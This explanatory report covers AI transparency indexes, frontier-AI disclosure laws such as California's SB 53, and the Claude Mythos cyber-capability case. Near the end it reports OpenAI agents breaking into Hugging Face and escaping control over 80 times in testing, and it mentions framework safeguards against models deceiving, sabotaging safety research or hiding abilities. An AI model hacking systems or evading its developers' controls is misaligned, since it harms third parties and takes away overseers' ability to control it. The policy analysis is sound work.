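A single release shows how one company behaved once, so judging the whole industry requires asking many companies the same questions, then asking again later. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities do this with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what companies make public about their main models. (A foundation model is a large model with many uses, such as GPT-4 or Gemini.) The AI Safety Index, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, grades companies' safety practices more broadly.

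Both indexes rank companies, so they are contests too. In *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Stanford HAI's article on the 2023 launch, index co-creator Rishi Bommasani hopes that companies will become more open once they see how they compare with their competitors.

### Three editions of the transparency index

The transparency index has 100 yes-or-no questions about a company's flagship model. In the latest edition, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern how people use it. A company gets a point for each question it answers well enough in public.

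| Edition | Developers scored | Average | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The developers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies for themselves, the researchers for the other six |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 questions as the first edition. The average score was 21 points higher, partly because the researchers now asked developers to write their own reports, which included information the developers had never made public before.

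*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average transparency score fell by 17 points from the previous edition. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last.

### How much of the fall is real?

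Much of the fall comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell about 6 points, from 55 to 49. Five companies averaging about 63 left the index after 2024, which accounts for roughly another 3 points. The remaining 8 or 9 points come from four newcomers with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14).

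Even the 6-point fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote the questions. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 came from changing, splitting or merging old ones. Some became stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, even an incomplete one, but now it has to list the capabilities it trained for in the later stages of training. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by four of the researchers, acknowledges the new criteria but still presents the result as a decline.

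Fewer companies also took part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Companies whose reports the researchers had to write scored about half as high as the others, partly because a company can use its own report to publish facts that no outsider could find.

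But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six items that leave a public trace, such as a change log or a downloadable model. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six, and the others averaged 3.5. Mistral and Anthropic both wrote a report in 2024, and neither did in 2025. Anthropic lost only 5 points, so the missing report is unlikely to explain most of the 37 points Mistral lost. Mistral's flagship model had also changed from downloadable to closed.

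Some of the information that companies appear not to disclose is probably public but was missed in the search. For the six companies without their own reports, the researchers had an AI agent look for the same information. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 13 questions per company, and missed material they had found on 8.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Wan and colleagues' paper came out in a journal in 2026, so its figures are sometimes dated 2026, but they describe the models companies considered their flagships in May 2025.

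### What companies stopped disclosing

Cases where a company withheld information it used to publish are better evidence of a decline than average scores, because they don't depend on how strict the scoring is. Wan and colleagues give several examples.

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Training data of 1.2 trillion tokens; training compute of 6 × 10²³ operations | Neither |
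| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power | No provider |
| OpenAI | How reviewers and software detect misuse, and when it warns or bans users | Much less, mainly that the model can refuse to create some images |
| Meta | 16,000 chips of a named type | Type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |
| Meta | Three categories of behaviour the model should avoid | No such list |

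Most of these items concern data and computing power. OpenAI's account of how it enforces its rules and Meta's list of unwanted behaviours relate more closely to safety, but none of the items is a result from a dangerous-capability evaluation. Companies had published few such results before 2024, so they had little to withdraw.

AI21 Labs, a small Israeli company that sells mainly to businesses, also withdrew information, although it had the third-highest transparency score in 2025. A company can therefore become more secretive without being near the top of a leaderboard. Wan and colleagues link the withdrawals to AI's broader change from a research field into a commercial market, which is an argument about competition but not specifically about records.

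### More about skill than danger

In the 2025 index, twelve of the thirteen companies published capability test results when they released their flagship model, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published results from tests of the harm it might cause. Google, Meta, Alibaba and xAI were among the eight that published capability results but no risk results that met the index's standard.

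Wan and colleagues explain the difference by noting that capability scores help sell a model, while a published risk can be used against the company in a lawsuit. This fits the idea that companies publish whatever wins them attention. However, Writer, which sells AI to businesses and came second in the index, was also one of the eight. Few people would describe Writer as racing for records, so ordinary marketing and fear of lawsuits may be enough to produce the gap.

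Readers often couldn't check the results that companies did publish. Two companies released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, but only IBM did so for its risk tests. Three companies measured how well their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, which is test data that also appears in the training data. This omission suits a company that wants a record, since measuring the overlap can only lower its score or leave it unchanged.

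The comparison dates from an unusually bad period. The flagship models included Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and Grok 3, whose missing or thin safety documents drew heavy criticism in spring 2025. If the comparison were repeated with the flagships of autumn 2026, many more companies would probably have risk results at launch.

### Company priorities or pressure from the race?

Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores depend less on "systemic pressures" than on how much priority each company gives to transparency. Their main evidence is the range of scores. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14 in the same industry and year. If the market forced companies to keep secrets, IBM should not have been able to score that high. On questions about data and computing power, IBM got every point and Mistral got none.

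The range of disclosure scores is weaker evidence against the idea that the race makes companies secretive than it first appears, because some companies face more competitive pressure than others. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78, and none of them was a serious contender for first place on the general leaderboards. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and xAI, which were competing for first place or had recently become famous for their leaderboard scores, averaged 32. That gap is roughly what we would expect if racing made companies secretive.

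Demand for information from business customers could also explain this pattern. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, which sell their models mainly to other companies, averaged 68, while companies that serve both businesses and the public averaged 30. Unlike most people who use a chatbot at home, a bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the legal risk and has lawyers who ask where the training data came from. With only thirteen companies, nobody can separate the effect of customers from the effect of the race, because the companies with the most demanding customers are largely the ones that stayed out of the race.

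Competition is a weaker explanation for the differences among the competing labs. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI scored 35, and Anthropic met the standard on all but two of the questions where OpenAI did. xAI was competing for the same leaderboards and scored 14. Midjourney, which makes images and wasn't competing for those leaderboards, also scored 14. So company priorities matter a lot, as Wan and colleagues argue, but competition may affect those priorities. A company's leaders may give transparency a low priority because they think disclosure will help a rival.

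Companies sometimes cite competition as a reason for withholding information. In Anthropic's report, the response to 27 of the 100 questions was that the company withholds the information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google said its training compute figures could help competitors work out its methods and might also help attackers. These statements are good evidence that competition keeps some information private, but they support trade secrets as the explanation more than the race for records.

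### What the AI Safety Index adds

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute's staff collected material on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33. Z.ai, which the transparency index does not cover, scored 0.88.

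The table compares the two indexes. A dash means that the index did not score the company.

| Company | Transparency index, 2024 | Transparency index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | – |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | – |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 2.66 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | 0.47 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | 0.87 |
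| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0.33 |
| xAI | – | 14 | 0.65 |

The eight companies that appear in both indexes rank in a fairly similar order in each, with DeepSeek the main exception. DeepSeek earned points in the transparency index for describing how it trained its model, which counts for little in the safety index.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its views affect what it measures. One of the ten indicators under "information sharing" is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Another is whether the company filled in the institute's own survey. A company could publish every test it ran and still lose credit on both. The outside panel limits the institute's influence over the grades, but the panel worked from evidence the institute selected, and individual grades are confidential.

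Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once said they would pause development if a model came too close to certain dangers. According to the institute, all four have since weakened or dropped those pledges, and some now make them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. A reviewer wrote that OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if rivals behave differently.

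These clauses are stronger evidence about motive than any score, because the companies mention competitors in their own policies. But the clauses cover when to stop, not what to publish, and reviewers could criticise the weaker versions because the companies published those too. The clauses do affect disclosure indirectly, because when a promise to run a test depends on what rivals do, readers who see no result cannot tell whether the company broke the promise.

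The survey also brought out some new information. OpenAI disclosed the unflattering fact that outside testing of its model was complete only "after some period of broad internal use". The institute reports that no other company explained how its outside tests related to internal use. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. xAI did not, though it had answered every earlier one.

### Openness as a selling point

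If buyers or researchers reward openness, competition can increase it. IBM is the clearest example. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* says transparency has been a selling point of the company's Granite models from the beginning. Heiko Ludwig, who manages the data platforms for the models, says IBM's pitch to customers has always been "Here is how the sausage is made". IBM also promotes its transparency score of 95 as a record in product marketing and contrasts it with the falling scores of most other developers.

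IBM has more to gain from openness than most of its rivals and less to lose. It says that it avoided copyrighted material in training, so a list of its sources is less useful to someone who wants to sue. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters cost about $10 million to build. A competitor with far more money learns little from how it was made. The model is also too small to raise many of the questions about weapons and hacking that Anthropic and OpenAI cover at length in their system cards. Although IBM is open about its data, it was not on METR's list of published frontier safety frameworks.

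The 2024 edition of the transparency index is broader evidence because it affected many companies at once. On average, developers published new information on 16.6 of the 100 questions. Every company that had also appeared in the 2023 edition published something new. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned about half their points from facts they had not made public before. Most of the new information concerned computing power, rules for users, and the people who label training data, rather than tests for danger.

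The 2025 edition of the index led to some disclosures about security. An earlier study of companies' promises to the White House had found that 11 of 16 signatories had published nothing about how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies they assessed now published this information, in some cases because the researchers had asked for it.

But a company can stop taking part in this kind of contest, as China's supercomputing centres did with the TOP500 list. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among the companies that declined to take part in 2025. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The five large American companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little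 from a very good one. If so, an index can more easily bring the worst performers up to the average than encourage any company to lead.

Companies may also tell officials and partners more while telling the public less. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, reports that developers increasingly share information privately, while progress on public disclosure is uneven.

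### Claude Mythos Preview: a warning and an advertisement

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it would not offer the model to the general public, largely because of its skill at hacking. In tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and written working attacks on them. Anthropic gave access to a group of organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair the flaws first.

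Companies that set records in mathematics with internal models have mostly published nothing about those models' safety. Anthropic instead published a system card of about 245 pages, its first for a model without a general release. It also stated that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. The public could not read the card until six weeks after staff began using an early version of the model on February 24.

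The same card describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over the company's previous best model, so its warnings about danger were also claims to be ahead. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who suspected Anthropic of planting seeds in "the hype garden", because outsiders could not test the model without access to it. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had made an alarming video about the model soon after the announcement. When asked later in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* whether people had exaggerated its abilities, he put himself at 50/50.

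Some outsiders did get access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that has measured models' hacking skills since 2023. The model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, while no model could solve any before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

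The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. It concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly protected ones.

Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding software flaws from writing code to exploit known ones. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploiting flaws, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a wide uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

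The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, the new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

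Anthropic's claim of a leap in both skills held up well for one and remains uncertain for the other. Epoch AI also found that some of the disagreement arose because some testers had used an early version of the model, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while others had used the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners. Clearly labeling each result with the version tested would have avoided much of the argument. Epoch AI's review isn't fully independent, since several of its benchmark scores come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents.

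Even if a claim is largely true, the company's reason for making it may be unclear. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public, at least for a while, which is a lot to give up for publicity, but it also gained enormous attention. Companies take a risk when they describe their models as dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded successor, within days of its release in June, citing national security. The suspension was temporary, but a company that expects such a response has a reason to describe its next model less dramatically.

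The case does show that competition can lead labs to publish results about dangerous capabilities. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that other leading companies made similar announcements about hacking. This kind of rivalry doesn't give them the same reason to publish failures of their safeguards.

### Safetywashing

More disclosure is not always useful. Safetywashing means presenting disclosures or scores as safety progress when they do little to make a system safer. One Future of Life Institute reviewer made this complaint about companies that promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

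Safety benchmarks make it easy to present capability gains as safety progress by accident. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety benchmarks with a general measure of capability across dozens of models. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models scored higher, so a company that reports a better score on one of them may only be repeating that its model is more capable.

One can correct for this by comparing a model's safety score with the score expected at its level of capability. Suppose that, across many models, each extra point of capability comes with 0.8 extra points on a safety benchmark. If a new model gains 10 points in capability and 9 in safety, the capability gain would predict 8 of those 9 points, so only 1 is evidence of additional work on safety.

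The correction can be too harsh. If a more capable model gives fewer false medical answers, its users are safer, whatever the cause. The correlation matters more when a company cites the score as evidence about a different danger, such as help with weapons, which greater ability may increase.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes the model as the company's best-aligned so far by nearly every measure it had. The card also rates the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as very low but higher than for earlier models, because a more capable system can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. A press release with only the alignment scores would have been accurate but would have misled readers about the risk.

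Indexes can also reward empty disclosures. In the transparency index, a company can get a point for stating that it lacks certain information and naming the supplier that has it. Wan and colleagues noticed that almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples they had sent. This is partly a success, because standard answers are easier to compare, but it also shows how closely a company will tailor its answers to the index. In the AI Safety Index, several companies with no safety framework got slightly better grades because they had signed general commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

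### How to test whether the race is the cause

Neither index can separate the effect of the race from other possible causes, because each gives a company one score per edition, combining releases that claimed a record with those that did not. The trend over time does not separate them either. Competition grew more intense throughout 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the average transparency score rose by 21 points and then fell by 17, so blaming competition for the fall leaves the rise unexplained.

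A better study would compare releases by the same company. For each release, researchers would record how many of the six safety-relevant details the company published by launch day, and whether it announced a record. They could then estimate

*D* = *a* + *bR* + *cK* + error.

*D* is the number of details, and *R* is 1 for a release with a record announcement and 0 otherwise. *K* is the model's capability on some common scale, and *a* is the company's usual level of openness, which varies by company. If the race reduces disclosure, *b* should be negative, meaning that a company publishes less than usual when it claims a record. The people who count the details should not know which releases came with a record announcement.

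Including *K* matters because stronger models get more tests. Without it, a company might seem to publish more when it sets a record only because its record-setting models are the ones it worries about most. But *K* doesn't account for companies choosing when to claim a record. A major launch tends to get both a bold claim and a long card, as GPT-6 Astra's did.

The timing of a rival's launch is a better measure of pressure because the company doesn't control it. Researchers could compare a company's releases within three weeks of a competitor's major launch to that company's other releases. They should also record the date of each document, since pressure may delay a card rather than make it less detailed.

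Such a study needs many releases. If 20% of ordinary releases and 40% of those under pressure came without a safety report on launch day, researchers would need about 80 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference. The five leading American companies have had far fewer major launches than that since early 2025. The 857 Chinese models that SemiAnalysis reviewed would be a good starting point for a larger sample if someone added launch dates and record claims. But so few of those models came with any safety result that the difference might be hard to see.

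The most useful evidence is in the companies' internal schedules, which would show whether a company moved a launch forward after a rival's announcement and cut into planned testing time. A regulator or a court could ask for the planned and revised launch dates and the test dates. Outsiders have had to rely on unnamed sources, as they did when OpenAI reportedly brought forward GPT-5.2.

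## Do disclosure laws change what developers publish?

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required developers of the most powerful AI models to publish some information about each model by the day they release it. Such disclosure was previously voluntary. New York, the European Union, South Korea and China also have rules, but they differ in what companies must report and whether the public sees it.

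### What the rules require

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), anyone who develops such a model must publish a transparency report by the time they make the model available to others. A company could complete the basic report without running any safety tests, since it covers only the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions.

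Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. For each new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow the framework. They can put these summaries in the model's system card. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack.

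SB 53 therefore requires companies to summarize two of the six safety-relevant details, test results and the role of outside testers. A company has to mention the safeguards its framework calls for, but it doesn't have to say how well they work. SB 53 also lets it leave out test conditions, training data and training compute, although another California law, AB 2013, requires a high-level summary of training data.

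| Rules | Is a report due at launch? | Is it public? | Does it cover internal models? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes, in summary | Yes, in confidential summaries to the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, in summary | Yes, much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, with short extensions | Officials get the full report, the public a summary only where necessary | In part, through reports to officials | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
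| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No, but results go to the science ministry | No | Not specifically | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China, rules for public AI services | Yes, before the service opens | No | No | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its final version closely follows SB 53. Illinois had enacted a similar law by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

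The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the stricter duties for the most powerful models. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each such model, but they have to publish a summary only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. California's SB 53 requires publication without that condition, so Californians have a firmer right to a report than Europeans do, although European officials should learn more.

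South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, and the government promised no fines for at least the first year. In China, developers report through a private filing with the internet regulator. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, is guidance rather than law, and the country's planned general AI law is not yet in force.

### How a common deadline alters the race

A company that delays a launch to finish its safety report may lose a record to a rival that doesn't. Suppose company A finishes a model on March 1 and company B finishes a slightly better one on March 11, and each needs 14 days to complete a report. If A waits for its report and B skips one, B launches on March 11 and A on March 15, so A never holds the record. If the law requires both to publish a report before launch, A launches on March 15 and B on March 25, so A holds the record for ten days, just as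 it would have if neither had written a report.

The best argument for regulating the timing of disclosure is that the law binds a company's rivals too. A company that wants to publish on time, but fears being the only one to do so, can then publish without falling behind in the race.

Companies still compete under the deadline. If B can write its report in two days, it launches on March 13 and beats A. SB 53 sets no minimum length, so companies in a close race have a reason to write the shortest report that complies. They can also start writing earlier, which would be better.

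A company can avoid the deadline more easily by announcing a record before it releases the model. SB 53's deadline applies when a company makes a model available to others, not when it announces a score. Company A could announce its record on March 1, get the press coverage, and publish its report two weeks later, when it releases the model. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their mathematical results from internal models without releasing the models.

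The fine is also too small to make companies meet the deadline by itself. In the earlier illustration, a company that waited two weeks lost 24% of the value of its record. A $1 million fine, even if certain, would outweigh that loss only if the record were worth less than about $4.2 million. OpenAI estimated that the computing for its Navier–Stokes proof alone cost millions of dollars. Large companies presumably comply mostly because a breach would damage their reputation, upset business customers or invite a wider lawsuit. The EU's maximum fine is much more serious, at 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion.

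SB 53's fines also apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a large enough model has to publish the basic report, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### What the laws miss

California's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations exempts many record-setting models. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's 10²⁵. The Korean national models with published figures all took fewer, and South Korea's law has the same threshold as California's. By the usual estimate, Tencent's Hy4 would reach 10²⁶ only after training on about 340 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many as V3 used. Efficient models can therefore compete near the top of a leaderboard without their developers having to report under California's law.

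In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concede that thresholds are often imperfect but argue that lawmakers need them and should be ready to replace the measure a threshold is based on if it stops working. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter AI safety bill. SB 53 partly follows the report's advice by requiring the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

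Under the older promises, OpenAI could decide for itself in 2025 that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. SB 53 has the advantage of using a training compute threshold instead. But outsiders cannot check whether a model crosses the threshold, because the law doesn't require companies to publish their training compute.

Companies also have some freedom to decide what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version, and each company explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without a separate system card two months after the law took effect. If Pro is only the ordinary model run several times, OpenAI can reasonably argue that it didn't modify the model.

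Early access is another unclear case. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can develop or evaluate it does not make a safety report due. Google's cybersecurity partners, for example, got Gemini 4 Argon before its safety report came out. The report was already due if those partners were using Argon to do their work, but not if they were mainly testing it. The two are hard to separate when the work is finding security flaws.

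SB 53 does cover internal models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so a mathematician who wants to know how OpenAI controlled the model behind its latest proof will learn nothing from them, though a state official might.

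The laws also have limited reach abroad. A foreign company that offers a large enough model in California has to comply, but the state would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no offices or assets there. Once a company releases an open-weight model, users in California can download it from anywhere.

### Did documents appear because of the laws?

Disclosure laws clearly led developers to publish some documents. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries of their training data under AB 2013, which took effect on the same day as SB 53. Even these summaries are a change for companies that usually keep their training data secret, but they don't let outsiders check for train-test overlap. Anthropic also published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, a month before it had to.

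The improvement in system cards is harder to credit to the laws. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already publishing theirs on launch day for flagship models in the second half of 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 only on September 29. The companies may have been preparing for the law, but they may also have been reacting to the months of bad publicity they had just been through.

The timing fits EU law better. The AI Act's disclosure duties began on August 2, 2025, and xAI published the missing model card for Grok 4 on August 20. But Grok 4 had launched in July, and the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. If the Act prompted the card, xAI published it two years before it had to. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice and still published a fairly detailed report on Muse Spark in 2026, so a company could improve without signing.

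xAI released Grok 4 with no safety document at all. Among the main launches examined here, no large American developer has done the same with a major new model since January 2026. This is a fairer test of SB 53, and the result is consistent with the law working. But good practice was already spreading, and the law may simply have made it harder for developers to go back.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

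OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026 tested SB 53 five weeks after the law took effect. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that the company believed it had finally pulled ahead in AI coding, one of the industry's most closely watched races. Mowshowitz noted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day, with a 212-page system card.

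Even under this pressure, OpenAI published its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) on the day the model launched. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the complaint was about what OpenAI had done. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that the company rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI had released the model without them, which would violate state law because SB 53 makes a company's framework binding.

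OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It also admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and staff judgment, while an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the launch. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

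The second answer is more persuasive. SB 53 requires a company that changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could avoid that requirement if it were free to reinterpret its promises in the card for the model they should restrain. OpenAI's good faith may not excuse it either, because SB 53 makes an exception for misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not for failing to follow a framework.

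The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No fine over the model appears to have followed.

The critics relied on two documents that OpenAI itself had published, so disclosure worked as its supporters hope. But the dispute may also teach companies to promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 requires very little of companies, because they can adopt safety plans of their choice and change them as needed. A precise plan is easier to break, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to write a vague one.

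### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considered the narrower law a mistake. SB 53 requires companies to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

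OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that expects stricter rules anyway has a reason to want its rivals to face them too.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies, and he blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

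In the complaint, Bonta also writes that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He accuses the company of refusing to give details of all these incidents and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If that is right, an investigation revealed a number that was missing from OpenAI's long system cards, but the company still withheld most of the detail.

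OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. A spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) said the lawsuit singles OpenAI out for a problem that every major lab has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the break-in. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can publish a great deal about one incident and little about 80 others.

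A trial could also reveal OpenAI's internal schedules, which SB 53 does not make public. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the figures will be anonymous totals. In *Trust but Verify*, a long study of how to implement SB 53, Ziosi (2026) agrees that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the study's contributors now works for Anthropic, and another works for the state office that receives the reports.

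### When the government sees the model first

An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for companies to give the US government access to a top model up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, argues that the framework works like licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licence requirement. The delayed public release of GPT-5.6 is an example.

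Officials may therefore know what a model can do a month before customers know it exists. This could improve safety, because government testers can consult classified information about weapons and ask for changes while the company can still make them. But the framework does not require anyone to publish the findings. *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework itself.

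A 30-day wait is also a serious disadvantage in a race. If a rival takes the record at a rate of 0.02 per day, as assumed earlier, the wait reduces the record's expected value to a company by about 45%. If the scheme were truly voluntary, the companies most worried about their rivals would be the first to stay out. Government pressure on every leading lab removes that problem, much as a legal deadline does. The wait also weakens the common excuse that there was no time to write a safety report, because the company has handed over a finished model a month before release.

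### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Companies object that disclosure helps competitors and attackers. SB 53 lets them redact what they need to to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The company still decides first what is secret, but an investigator can later compare the redacted and full versions. This improves on the voluntary promises, which left investigators nothing to compare.

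xAI has taken the objection to court. It sued to block AB 2013, arguing that a summary of its training data would give away trade secrets and that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* reports that Judge Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's argument too general. The company had not shown that its own data differed from its competitors' in a way that deserved protection. The judge left room for a better-supported claim. It can't help xAI that OpenAI and Anthropic, with at least as much to lose, posted their summaries without suing.

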